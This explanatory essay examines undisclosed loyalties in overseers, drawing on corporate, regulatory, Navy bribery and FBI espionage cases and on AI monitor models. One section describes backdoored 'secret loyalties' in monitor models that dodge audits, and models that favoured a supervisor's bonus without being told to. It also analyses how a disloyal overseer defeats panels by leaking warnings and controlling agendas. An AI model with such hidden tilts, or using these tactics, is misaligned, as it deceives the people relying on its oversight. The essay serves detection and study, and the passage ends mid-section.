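# Undisclosed Loyalties in Oversight Bodies and How to Detect Them in Human and AI Overseers

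## What is an undisclosed loyalty, and how does it differ from bias or a conflict of interest?

An overseer is a person, body or AI model appointed to check others' conduct and report on it. Company directors watch managers, auditors check accounts, regulators inspect industries, and some AI models now check the work of other AI models for problems. An overseer has an undisclosed loyalty when it secretly serves someone other than the party it is supposed to serve. The problem is familiar from espionage and company law, and AI researchers have recently begun to study a version of it in their own systems.

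*SEC v. Craigie*, an American case from 2024, has all the elements of an undisclosed loyalty. James R. Craigie ran Church & Dwight, a consumer goods maker, until 2015 and stayed on its board afterwards. From 2019 to 2023 he was an independent director, meaning one who, in the board's judgment, has no material relationship with the company. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), alleged that between January 2020 and March 2023 he never told the board about his close friendship with a senior executive of the company. It also alleged that he paid more than $100,000 for the executive and the executive's spouse to join him on international holidays, and that he encouraged the executive to keep the friendship quiet. Craigie settled without admitting or denying the allegations. He agreed to a $175,000 penalty, a five-year bar from serving as an officer or director, and an injunction against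 further violations of the rules on proxy statements, the documents a company sends shareholders before they vote. The court approved the settlement, according to *SEC Enforcement Action Against Church & Dwight Director* by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

The shareholders were the official principal, the party on whose behalf an overseer is supposed to act. Craigie was the overseer, and the company's managers, including the executive, were the overseen. If the allegations are right, the executive was also the hidden principal, the party an overseer secretly serves instead of the official one. In other cases, the hidden principal may not be among the overseen.

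Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog on corporate governance, details the SEC's allegations about how Craigie helped his friend, an executive at the company. In 2022 the chief executive told the board that he was thinking of retiring. In board meetings Craigie, like some other directors, voiced concern about the internal candidates, including his friend. But he and the executive then allegedly approached a close friend and former boss of the executive about the job, and Craigie passed on that person's résumé without mentioning the connections. He had allegedly indicated to the executive that this appointment could help the executive get the top job later. A fellow director would have seen Craigie criticise the person he was allegedly helping. The board's special committee said more cautiously that Craigie had leaked confidential details of the search, which he "may have done" to give the executive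 a long-term advantage.

The board had little chance of noticing because it relied on directors for information about their own loyalties. Mondaq's *SEC Charges Former CEO and Board Member with Failure to Disclose Friendship* explains that the board's primary tool for judging independence was a questionnaire that each director filled in every year. The form gave commercial, banking, family and other ties as examples of material relationships. It did not list friendship, but it also asked about "any other relationship" with the company or its management. Craigie answered "no" in 2021, 2022 and 2023.

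### Three conditions

An overseer has an undisclosed loyalty when a commitment to a hidden principal affects the overseer's work and someone conceals that commitment from the people who rely on the work.

Commitment is the easiest to misread, because "loyalty" suggests warmth. Kleinig's *Loyalty* (2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes loyalty as a "practical disposition" to stick with an attachment that one values for its own sake, even when that takes some sacrifice. On this view, loyalty is judged by conduct rather than strength of feeling, and one way to test for it is to ask what a person would do if a rival tried to win them over. For oversight, we can drop the requirement that the attachment be valued for its own sake, because an auditor who takes money to stay silent may despise the person paying. The relevant commitment is a settled readiness to put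 one party's interests first, which can rest on friendship, money, ideology or fear.

An undisclosed loyalty has an actual effect on judgment, while a conflict of interest is only a risk of one. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report on medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or a favour to a friend, may unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The conflict exists whether or not the influence ever happens, so saying that a doctor has one is a judgment about the doctor's situation, not the doctor. The reasons for this definition are practical. Outsiders can rarely establish a professional's motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive.

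An allegation of undisclosed loyalty concerns what the overseer actually does, which makes it harder to prove than a conflict of interest. The SEC charged Craigie over proxy statements that wrongly called him independent, and it could support that charge with the trips and the questionnaires. It did not have to show that he had changed the outcome of the search for a chief executive.

In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), the legal scholar Rodwin prefers an older legal definition to the 2009 one. Under the legal definition, a conflict exists when a person has an obligation to serve a party and also has incentives or conflicting loyalties that encourage the person to breach it. This definition starts from a duty rather than two competing interests, and it explicitly covers loyalty to friends. Rodwin agrees that a conflict is not itself a breach. He also warns against stretching the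 term to cover a researcher's intellectual commitments, since every possible source of bias would then count as a conflict. The same warning applies to loyalty, because every overseer would be disloyal if any sympathy for a party's point of view counted as disloyalty.

Concealment is part of the definition because people can protect themselves from a conflicting tie only if they know it exists. Rodwin lists the options that disclosure creates in fiduciary law, which governs people who hold power on behalf of others who depend on them. The dependent party can end the relationship, insist that the fiduciary stop the conflicting activity, or take other protective measures. It may also consent and carry on because the arrangement is worth the risk. A court that knows of the conflict can supervise the fiduciary's work.

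### Five cases

The conditions are easier to judge against examples. The five below are hypothetical.

| Case | Commitment | Effect | Concealment | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A director declares a shareholding in a supplier | A stake, perhaps nothing more | Possible | No | Conflict of interest |
| An honest inspector goes easy on every firm | No | Yes | No | Bias |
| A regulator has come to share the industry's outlook | Arguable | Yes | Unclear | Capture, if the industry brought it about |
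| An auditor takes a bribe from the company under audit | Yes, for pay | Yes | Yes | Undisclosed loyalty, through collusion |
| A foreign service plants a spy in a security agency | Yes | Yes, perhaps only when the chance comes | Yes | Undisclosed loyalty |

If the director with the shares had kept quiet about them, that would be a concealed conflict of interest and probably a breach of the company's rules. It would become an undisclosed loyalty only once the shares affected the director's work.

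The lenient inspector does change the work, and the public may suffer for it, but the leniency benefits no one in particular. The inspector would write the same report if one firm were swapped for another. This is bias in the ordinary sense, a steady lean in one direction. An inspector who keeps misreading the gauges is making errors with no consistent direction, and will wrongly pass some firms and wrongly fail others. A single bad report could come from bias, error or loyalty, and it usually takes several reports to tell which.

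The bribed auditor and the spy both meet all three conditions, but the auditor is colluding and the spy need not be. Collusion is an agreement or tacit understanding between an overseer and the overseen to hide something from the official principal. The spy's commitment predates the job, and the people whose conduct the spy reviews may not know that anything is wrong.

A planted spy might do honest work for years while waiting for the one file that matters. It would be odd to say that the loyalty begins only when the file arrives, so it seems sensible to count an effect even when it depends on an occasion that has not yet come up. This fits the idea that we test loyalty by asking what someone would do if a rival tried to win them over.

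### The regulator who does not know

The hard case is a regulator who has absorbed the industry's outlook, which is usually called regulatory capture. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a careful definition by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. They consider regulation captured when it is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Because this definition depends on the industry's intent and not the regulator's, even a perfectly sincere regulator can be captured.

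The law professor Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, uses the term "cultural capture" for cases that have the same outcomes as ordinary capture but involve no corruption. According to the economics site ProMarket, he proposes that regulators lean towards positions held by people they see as part of their own group or as higher in status, and that social relationships have a similar effect. Kwak also admits that the hard part was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology". A regulator may favour light rules because of years of lunches with bankers, or because the regulator has read the evidence and thinks that light rules work. The two cases look much alike to an outsider, and perhaps to the regulator too, since the 2009 medical report notes research suggesting that a secondary interest can influence people without their knowing it.

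Commitment and effect can both be present here without the regulator's knowledge, but regulators cannot conceal a loyalty they do not know they have. The most workable test is whether anyone, including the industry, is keeping relevant information from the official principal. A regulator who argues in public speeches that the industry is right conceals nothing, and critics can answer the speeches. A regulator who leaves regular holidays with industry lawyers off a required form has hidden the tie, even if they honestly believe the holidays are irrelevant and do not recognise the tie's influence. If the industry set up the friendship to gain influence and did not disclose that purpose, the industry is the one concealing it.

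This leaves many regulators whom no outsider could confidently classify, and they probably matter more than the spies. Rodwin observes that extreme disloyalty is easier to identify, while subtle or unintentional compromises of loyalty are more frequent and harder to recognise. The SEC's allegations against Craigie describe an extreme case. According to Foley & Lardner's summary of the complaint, he told the executive not to disclose the trips, to avoid the impression that he favoured the executive as the next chief executive. A regulator who is unaware of their own loyalty to the industry would give no such instruction and would sincerely deny being loyal to it.

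### What loyalty can mean for an AI model

If an overseer can be disloyal without knowing it, the idea can also apply to a machine. A monitor model is an AI model that reviews the actions or outputs of people or other AI models and flags problems. Lamerton and Roger (2026) used a simple one in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They took samples of 100 conversations from data they had used to train other models, part of which they had deliberately tampered with. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and they checked how many of the highest-rated conversations came from the tampered part. In this kind of setup, the rating model is the overseer, and the official principal is whoever relies on the ratings.

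A model can be called loyal if it has a stable tendency to favour one party in its judgments. This use of the word describes the model's behaviour and does not depend on whether it has feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses a similar puzzle about dogs. Calling a dog loyal may be just a convenient description of its behaviour, and a dog that a burglar distracts with a steak has not betrayed its owner but was inadequately trained.

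The tilt is something that a researcher can measure. Take a large set of conduct reports and let S(x, A) be the level of concern that the monitor assigns to conduct x when party A is responsible. Then present the same reports again with party B's name in place of A's. The tilt towards A, relative to B, is

average over x of [S(x, B) − S(x, A)].

A monitor that is equally lenient with everyone scores zero, like the honest inspector, and random errors cancel out over enough reports. A score that stays positive means that the monitor treats A more leniently than B for the same conduct. The comparison is fair only if no other difference between A and B, such as a record of past violations, justifies different treatment.

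So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, ran a swap of this kind on models acting as business advisers. The models had to recommend whether a fictional company should cut an investment. Cutting would raise short-term income and help an executive reach a bonus target, at the expense of long-term value. Every model faced the same decision and reported to the chief executive, and only the recipient of the bonus changed. When the company was about to miss the target, the models shifted towards cutting by 12.2 percentage points if the bonus was their supervisor's and by 4.2 points if it was another executive's, although nobody had told them to favour their supervisor. The size of the gap is quite uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.6 to 13.4 points, and the check covered only four models, none near the current frontier. So and Imas define all their terms by outputs and say that these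 are "not claims about intent".

An investigator can often find evidence of a human overseer's commitment outside their judgments, in travel receipts or bank records. A model has no such records. Unless someone can examine its internal workings or training history, the only sign of its commitment is a tilt in its judgments, which may not appear for long periods. Lamerton and Roger define the loyalties they study as a measurable rise, compared with a baseline, in the probability of outputs favouring one party, which occurs only under a particular activation condition.

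An AI overseer's loyalty can also be concealed, though the overseer may not be the one concealing it. AI researchers use "secret loyalty" only for deliberate cases. In *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the term means that someone has "intentionally caused" a model to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to the model's operators, auditors and users. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* contrasts this with overt loyalties, such as directives in a model spec, the document where a developer sets out how its model should behave. People can read those directives and object to them. *Loyal Agents* (2026) uses "loyal" in a benign sense, for an agent that completes its principal's tasks without leaking information that the other side could exploit.

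Some undisclosed tilts are not deliberate. In July 2025 it emerged that xAI's model Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites the episode and notes that xAI acknowledged the behaviour as unintended. On that account, nobody planted or hid the behaviour, and Grok 4 resembles a regulator who has picked up the industry's outlook without noticing. If a developer found such a tilt in a monitor model and kept quiet about it, the tilt would still be unintended, but the developer would be concealing it.

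## Why does one disloyal overseer do more harm than one incompetent overseer?

An incompetent overseer makes mistakes regardless of who gains from them. A disloyal overseer needs to fail only when the hidden principal is at risk, and can do careful, honest work the rest of the time. Anyone comparing their records would probably prefer the disloyal one. When John Beliveau, a supervisor in the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), pleaded guilty in 2013 to taking bribes from a contractor under investigation, the prosecutor still called him "a decorated federal agent", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *NCIS Agent Pleads Guilty in International Navy Bribery Scandal*.

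Computer scientists draw a similar distinction when they study how programs learn from examples that contain errors. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) defines random classification noise as errors that affect every example with the same probability. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes random noise as "relatively benign". Malicious noise is much worse, because an adversary decides what the corrupted examples look like. Once the share of malicious examples exceeds a limit roughly proportional to the learner's target error rate, the learner can't reach that target with any amount of data or computing time. People who rely on an overseer's reports face a similar problem, because averaging over many reports helps them allow for random errors but not for errors that someone chose.

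### A panel of five

Suppose five overseers review a violation that really happened. Each detects it with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the panel acts if at least three vote to flag it. The panel's chance of success is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five detections:

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.9421.

So the panel does better than any of its members. Condorcet's jury theorem generalises this. If independent voters are each right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches one as the number of voters grows. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a programme to find hidden triggers in AI models, uses the theorem to explain why pooling many detectors works.

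The table shows what happens when one or two members are incompetent or disloyal. A warning lets the violator hide evidence, and the calculation assumes that this cuts each honest member's chance of detecting the violation from 0.8 to 0.4.

| Change to the panel | Chance of at least three votes to flag | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | As above | 94% |
| One member votes at random | 0.8192 + 0.5 × 0.1536 | 90% |
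| One member always votes to clear | 4(0.8)³(0.2) + (0.8)⁴ = 0.8192 | 82% |
| Two members always vote to clear | (0.8)³ = 0.512 | 51% |
| One member votes to clear and warns the violator | 4(0.4)³(0.6) + (0.4)⁴ = 0.1792 | 18% |
| One member votes to flag but warns the violator | 6(0.4)²(0.6)² + 0.1792 = 0.5248 | 52% |

In the second row, the four good members reach three votes without help 82% of the time. They get exactly two votes 15% of the time, and the random voter supplies the third in half of those cases.

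The warning causes most of the harm. In the last row, the disloyal member always votes to flag the violator, so anyone studying the votes would think this member was the strictest on the panel. Yet the panel does about as badly as one with two members who always vote to clear.

A disloyal overseer's vote alone does less harm than one might expect. *More, better or different?* (2024), a paper on jury theorems, shows that when two panels have the same size and average competence, the one with unequal members is more likely to be right. If four members each detect violations with probability 0.8 and a fifth never does, their average is 0.64 and the panel succeeds 82% of the time. A panel of five members at 0.64 each succeeds 75% of the time.

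These results depend heavily on the assumptions, and a different voting rule would change every row. The 0.4 is invented for the example. If a warning cut detection only to 0.6, the panel would succeed 48% of the time instead of 18%. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which is why a member who flags everything looks harmless.

The members' independence matters most. If all the honest members relied on the same file, they would be right or wrong together, and the panel would succeed only 80% of the time. One member's vote to clear would then make no difference, because the other four could still reach three votes, but whoever wrote the file would control the outcome.

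A disloyal member also needs to act only occasionally. Suppose the panel reviews 1,000 violations, ten of them committed by the hidden principal. A member who votes at random on every case causes about 46 extra misses. A disloyal member who works honestly on 990 cases, but warns the principal and votes to clear in the other ten, causes about eight. The disloyal member's individual detection rate is 79%, compared with 80% for an honest colleague and 50% for the random voter.

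The incompetent member is worse by number of missed violations. The disloyal member does more harm only if the protected violations matter more, and in this example each would have to do a little over six times the harm of an average violation. That seems easily met, since a hidden principal who makes the effort to secure an overseer presumably has a lot at stake. The protection also changes what the hidden principal dares to do. A violator has a 90% chance of being caught with a random voter on the panel but only an 18% chance with a disloyal member's help, and one who knows this may commit more than ten violations.

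### Powers beyond the vote

Beliveau's case shows how much an overseer can do without casting a vote. Leonard Francis, the contractor who bribed him, ran Glenn Defense Marine Asia, which supplied US Navy ships in Asian ports. Francis admitted bribing Navy officials and defrauding the Navy of tens of millions of dollars. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Leonard Glenn Francis Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*), and an appeals court upheld the sentence in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *‘Fat Leonard’ Jail Sentence for Navy Bribes Upheld on Appeal*, 2025). In the same affair, a judge dismissed the felony convictions of five retired Navy officers at the government's request, which cited prosecutorial errors (CBS News, *Judge dismisses felony convictions of 5 retired U.S. Navy officers*).

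**Advance knowledge.** Beliveau regularly searched confidential NCIS databases for reports on Francis's company and gave Francis copies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NCIS Supervisory Special Agent Sentenced to 12 Years in Prison*, the reports identified cooperating witnesses and described their testimony. They also showed which bills investigators were examining, which email accounts investigators had obtained and what they planned to do next. Beliveau also advised Francis on how to respond. His leaks and advice gave Francis the kind of warning described in the panel example, and they weakened the work of every honest investigator on the case. An American audit firm gained a similar advantage from leaked inspection plans. The FBI agent Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow, worked in counterintelligence.

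A disloyal overseer who decides which complaints to pursue may never need to write a false report. In 2007 the NCIS office in Manila received an anonymous letter, with documents, alleging that Leonard Francis's company had overcharged for a ship's visit. Agents showed the documents to the Navy's contracting office in Singapore, which replied that the allegations were false, and the case went no further. The Washington Post's *Navy repeatedly dismissed evidence ‘Fat Leonard’ was cheating fleet* (2016) reports that, according to court records, Francis was secretly paying two contracting officials in Singapore at the time. One of them, a supervisor named Paul Simpkins, later pleaded guilty and received a six-year sentence.

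**Control of the agenda.** A chair who decides what a committee votes on, and in what order, can sometimes get an outcome that every voting member dislikes. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind and illustrates it with four unnamed policies. The example below relabels those policies as responses to a suspected violation. The chair makes proposals but does not vote.

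| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Close the case | Private warning | Outside review | Full investigation |
| Member 1 | Full investigation | Close the case | Private warning | Outside review |
| Member 2 | Private warning | Outside review | Full investigation | Close the case |
| Member 3 | Outside review | Full investigation | Close the case | Private warning |

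A full investigation will go ahead unless the committee adopts a different plan. In each of three rounds, the chair may propose an alternative to the current plan. The chair proposes an outside review, then a private warning, then closing the case, and all three proposals pass.

The members can work out what the chair will do next, and they vote with the final outcome in mind. In the last round, members 1 and 3 prefer closing the case to a private warning, so they vote to close it. If the committee rejected the chair's proposal in either earlier round, the chair could still steer it to a private warning by the end. The choice in every round is therefore effectively between a private warning and closing the case, and the same two members prefer closing it. Yet all three members would have preferred the full investigation they started with. They could promise each other to reject every proposal,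 but in the last round members 2 and 3 would do better by breaking the promise and accepting an outside review.

Ali and colleagues show that, given enough rounds, the chair is sure to get their favourite outcome only if every other outcome has an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer. This condition usually holds when a decision has three or more dimensions, but rarely when it has one or two. A yes-or-no vote on whether a violation occurred gives the chair little control, so a disloyal chair has a reason to bundle it with questions about penalties, timing and publicity. The model also assumes a fixed deadline, and the chair has much less power if the committee can reopen the matter indefinitely.

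Evidence from real groups and laboratories supports a weaker version of the claim. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a flying club's vote on which aircraft to own. The researchers belonged to the club, had their own preferences, and had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that controlling the agenda alone can control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", though they did not know how wide that range was.

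Other members may not object, either. In the laboratory experiment in Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, chairs ordered the proposals to suit themselves. The other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did. In Plott and Merlob's *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, the organiser could steer a group's decision by setting up subcommittees, appointing their chairs and choosing their voting rules, and the participants thought the process was fair.

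A chair or senior official can also block a proposal. In 2010 a Navy lawyer drafted stricter rules on gifts from port contractors. Senior officers rejected the draft and spent two and a half years softening it. Two retired officers told The Washington Post that admirals friendly with Francis had blocked it.

Most members of an oversight body read a summary instead of the underlying evidence, so its writer can mislead all of them at once. During the SEC's examinations of Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment business, an assistant director asked a financial institution about trades that Madoff claimed to have cleared through it. The institution replied that his account had shown no activity in the period. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) reports the examiners' testimony that nobody shared this reply with them. Investigators found no disloyalty there, but a disloyal official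 could have withheld the reply on purpose with the same result. Subcommittees create a similar opportunity, because the full body usually sees only what they send it.

A disloyal overseer can discredit witnesses. Mike Lang, a former supply officer in Singapore, told The Washington Post that some contracting officials always sided with Francis's company and painted its critics as troublemakers. Another officer, David Schaus, reported a false sewage bill in 2006 and said that others in the Navy then made his life hell. Such treatment can discourage future complaints as well as the current one. A witness whose name has leaked to the suspect faces more direct pressure.

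**Choosing successors.** An overseer who helps pick new members can make a loyalty outlast their own term. In the panel example, a disloyal member who gets a like-minded colleague appointed cuts the panel's success from 82% to 51% without alerting anyone. The committee experiments do not test this power directly. Its abuse would be especially hard to spot because recommending a capable acquaintance is normal.

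### False assurance

A disloyal overseer also weakens checks by people outside the panel, who check less carefully when they believe that someone has already reviewed the matter. When potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined his operations. Those examinations had missed his fraud. Kotz, then the SEC's inspector general, found that they lent Madoff credibility and encouraged more people to invest, so those investors were worse off than if the SEC had not examined him at all.

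*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In the experiment, 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had apparently already checked, with the defects marked. The robot caught about 95% of the defects overall but missed five near the end. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while people following the robot found 3.3.

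Double-checking still helps when the first checker's misses are accidental. Assuming people left the robot's correct marks alone, the robot and human together found about 98% of the defects. But if a disloyal first checker deliberately passed a defect, the second checker would overlook it 34% of the time, based on the five defects the robot missed, compared with 16% if there had been no first check. These figures come from a small group of students and only five defects, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

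A supervisor might not notice the drop in vigilance. The people who followed the robot still examined almost all of each board and took their time, so the researchers suspect they looked just as long but paid less attention. *Lean back or lean in?* also describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey with two human checkers in sequence. When the first checker made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more errors. This suggests that a disloyal overseer's excellent general record is itself harmful, because colleagues who come to rely on it check less.

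### Failures that need no traitor

Most oversight failures have more ordinary explanations than disloyalty, such as inexperience, low staffing or too much trust in a respected person. The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. One version of one complaint listed about 30 warning signs and called it "highly likely" that he was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations, but never checked his trades with an independent third party. In two of the examinations, staff accepted implausible answers from him. Two offices examined him at the same time without knowing it until he told one of them about the other.

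The SEC's failure to catch Madoff could look like deliberate protection, so Kotz and his staff searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people to check. They found no evidence that anyone who worked on the cases had an improper connection with Madoff that influenced the work. They also did not find that an SEC official's romance with Madoff's niece had influenced the examinations. A search like this can't rule out a well-hidden loyalty, but it makes incompetence a much better explanation.

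A run of errors that all help the same party, as in the Madoff case, does not by itself show disloyalty, because any mistake in investigating a guilty person tends to help that person. A fairer test is whether the same overseers did better on similar complaints about other people. Even if they did, those cases may have been easier, and honest overseers also make more mistakes on hard cases. Disloyalty becomes more plausible when the errors favor one party in both easy and hard cases.

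In the Navy case, incompetence and disloyalty both contributed to the failure of oversight. NCIS opened 27 investigations into Francis's company from 2006 onwards and closed them all. It had cut its agents for economic crimes from 140 to eight after the attacks of September 2001, and until 2008 it had none in Asia. In one case, investigators caught the company using fake fuel receipts to claim $743,368 but closed the case because the Navy had not paid the bill. That decision can be explained without a bribe, but the general weakness gave Francis's informants cover because one more closed case looked normal.

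Incompetence is therefore the better first guess, and a charge of disloyalty needs evidence that incompetence cannot easily explain. One such sign is private information reaching the suspect. In December 2012, a Navy team trying to cut port costs recorded that a mole was passing its inside information to Francis's company, though the team could not identify the mole. Another sign is an effort to hide contact. Beliveau asked Francis to delete incriminating emails, and the two men used covert accounts. Francis's emails still held years of damning exchanges with his paid Navy informants, but The Washington Post reports that the authorities only narrowly got access to them in time.

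In 2013, to make Francis lower his guard, investigators planted false entries in the NCIS files stating that several investigations of him were closing for lack of evidence. That July, Francis texted the "good news" to an employee, and two months later he flew to San Diego, where agents arrested him. The trap worked because Francis's informants were passing on what they read, so it would not have exposed an overseer who passed on nothing and only voted to clear him.

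## How have spies inside counterintelligence gone undetected, and what exposed them?

A mole, a spy inside an intelligence service, is especially hard to catch when his own job is counterintelligence, the work of finding foreign spies. Like Beliveau in the Navy case, he can read the files on the people hunting him. He can also betray the sources best placed to identify him. Several moles avoided detection this way for years, even though at least one of them was careless.

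### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off for 21 years while working for the FBI, which leads the search for spies in the United States. The main public account is *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), an unclassified summary of a 674-page secret report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and first offered his services to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, in November 1979. He stopped in 1981, after his wife found him reading a GRU message in their basement. From October 1985 to December 1991 he worked for the KGB, which paid him at least $500,000 in cash and three diamonds. He returned to Russian intelligence in 1999. FBI agents arrested him on 18 February 2001, two months before he had to retire. He pleaded guilty and received a life sentence in 2002.

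His jobs gave him far more information than he needed. In New York he managed the office's counterintelligence database. At headquarters he worked in the budget unit, which collected sensitive material from the whole Intelligence Division, and then in the Soviet Analytical Unit, where staff knew the FBI's most sensitive Soviet sources. He returned to that unit as a supervisor in 1987 and later told investigators that its broad access had made the job "overwhelmingly attractive". From 1995 he was the FBI's liaison at a State Department office. The work took a few hours a day, nobody evaluated his performance in six years, and he had a computer connected to the FBI's case files.

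Hanssen betrayed some sources partly to protect himself. According to the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs' *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), he gave the GRU the name of "Top Hat", one of its own officers and the highest-ranking Soviet military intelligence officer ever to spy for the West, because he feared the man might be a threat to him. In 1985 he gave the KGB the names of three more Soviet officers who were working for the Americans, and described them as risks to his security. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames betrayed the same three around the same time. The Soviets executed two of them and sentenced the third to 15 years of hard labour.

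Hanssen could also follow the search for moles. He gave the KGB an FBI report on possible Soviet spies in American intelligence. When he broke off contact in 1991, he knew the FBI and CIA had begun a new joint mole hunt. He said guilt had made him stop, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General was sceptical, since the hunt and the fall of the Soviet Union had both raised his risk of exposure.

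In spring 1999 Hanssen came across the FBI's biggest Russian espionage case in the bureau's computer system. The FBI was looking for a mole who turned out to be Hanssen himself, but it suspected a CIA officer, whose name Hanssen learned within a day. He also repeatedly searched the system for his own name, his address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after an allegation of wrongdoing. An audit would have shown searches that he could hardly have explained.

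### Missed warnings and the wrong suspect

Hanssen's colleagues and relatives noticed several warning signs. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer, and reported this to a supervisor. The brother-in-law and the supervisor later remembered the conversation very differently, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the supervisor had heard enough to justify some follow-up. The supervisor did nothing, and the FBI had no rule requiring him to pass the report on.

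In 1993 Hanssen approached a GRU officer in a garage, identified himself as an FBI agent and said he had worked for the KGB as "Ramon Garcia". The officer refused his package and told his superiors. Russia protested to the US government, apparently believing the Americans had staged the approach. The FBI investigated but did not identify Hanssen, who followed the inquiry on the bureau's computers.

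Later, FBI technicians discovered that he had tried to install password-cracking software. He told them he needed it to connect a colour printer, and faced no consequences. He never took a polygraph test or filled in a financial disclosure form at the FBI. His only background reinvestigation, in 1996, raised questions that nobody resolved.

These signs look clearer now than they did then. The Inspector General's office acknowledged that Hanssen's security breaches didn't necessarily show espionage, although they did show that he was unfit to handle secrets. He also seemed an unlikely spy because he attended Mass every day, had six children and held strongly anti-Communist views. But he deposited KGB cash under his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters, so he went undetected for so long more because checks were weak than because he was skilled.

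The FBI's poor records also protected him. In 1985 and 1986 the FBI and CIA lost nearly all their important Soviet sources. An FBI task force tried to find out how the Soviets had identified two of them, but document controls were so poor that it could not establish which employees had known about the cases. In September 1987 the task force reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, but it had not investigated any of the employees who had known about the cases.

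After Ames's arrest in 1994, the FBI looked for another mole and soon decided he worked at the CIA. It settled on an officer whom journalists later identified as Brian Kelley. The Inspector General's office considered him an understandable first suspect. An extensive investigation produced no conclusive evidence, but the investigators became convinced he was guilty. His behaviour sometimes seemed suspicious, and they believed an objective, scientific process had led them to him.

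The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that described him as a mole and asked whether prosecutors could charge him. Several senior FBI managers seriously doubted that he was one, but they did not make the squad reconsider, and the report did not mention their doubts. During the search, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until late 2000.

Information from a source then identified Hanssen. The public summary does not describe the source, but the journalist David Wise reported in his 2002 book *Spy* that a former Russian intelligence officer had sold the FBI material from the KGB's file for about $7 million. The material included a recording of the mole's voice, and agents who expected to hear Kelley recognised Hanssen instead. The FBI gave Hanssen a new job at headquarters so that it could watch him. It found $50,000 left for him at a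 drop site and arrested him six days later, after he had left a package at another site. The FBI later exonerated Kelley.

### What the FBI changed

The Inspector General's office made 21 recommendations in 2003 and checked on them four years later, in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007). It treated about seven as met. These covered:

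- prosecutors' involvement in spy cases
- lawyers' review of surveillance applications
- the handling of defectors
- managers' control of investigations
- outside assessments of the damage done by FBI spies
- the exclusion of possible suspects from investigations
- the supervision of agents working at other agencies

It found progress on most of the others. The number of people subject to mandatory random and periodic polygraph tests rose from 550 in 2001 to 18,384 in 2005, although the FBI conducted only 4,721 such tests in fiscal years 2002 to 2005. About 10,000 employees had to file financial disclosure forms in 2006. The FBI had also improved its monitoring of computer use, but it had only one official instructor for the case system that Hanssen had exploited, and it still had no way to stop someone from walking out with secret papers.

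The FBI was slower to carry out the recommendations that dealt most directly with a mole in its own ranks. It resisted creating a unit devoted solely to that possibility for several years and agreed only during the follow-up. It had asked the CIA for a senior officer to help run its counterespionage section, who might make the FBI less reluctant to suspect its own people, but the post was still empty. It also had no working central system for collecting adverse information about employees, so a report like the brother-in-law's could still fail to reach the right people.

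Leandro Aragoncillo's case tested the new arrangements. When he became an FBI intelligence analyst in July 2004, he had already passed secrets to Philippine officials while working in the US vice president's office. In a polygraph test before the FBI hired him, he denied ever disclosing classified information to an unauthorised person. According to FBI records, the test found no sign of deception.

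That November, a colleague saw the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted in a search on his screen. She knew his group worked on terrorism, so she told the security officer, explaining that the Hanssen case had made everyone more cautious. The officer doubted there was a problem, because anyone walking past could see the screen, and he didn't check the computer records.

Four months later, immigration officials contacted the office about Aragoncillo's involvement in an associate's immigration case. The FBI at first treated this as ordinary misconduct, and he kept searching its files every day. It did not audit his searches until that summer, and it arrested him in September 2005. He pleaded guilty and received a ten-year sentence. The training had worked to the extent that a colleague recognised and reported a warning sign, but the security officer responded much as the supervisor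 had in 1990.

### Ames, Philby, Montes and Laatsch

Other moles had different motives and employers, but routine screening did not expose them either. Ana Montes was an analyst rather than a counterintelligence officer, but her agency relied on her judgments about the government she secretly served.
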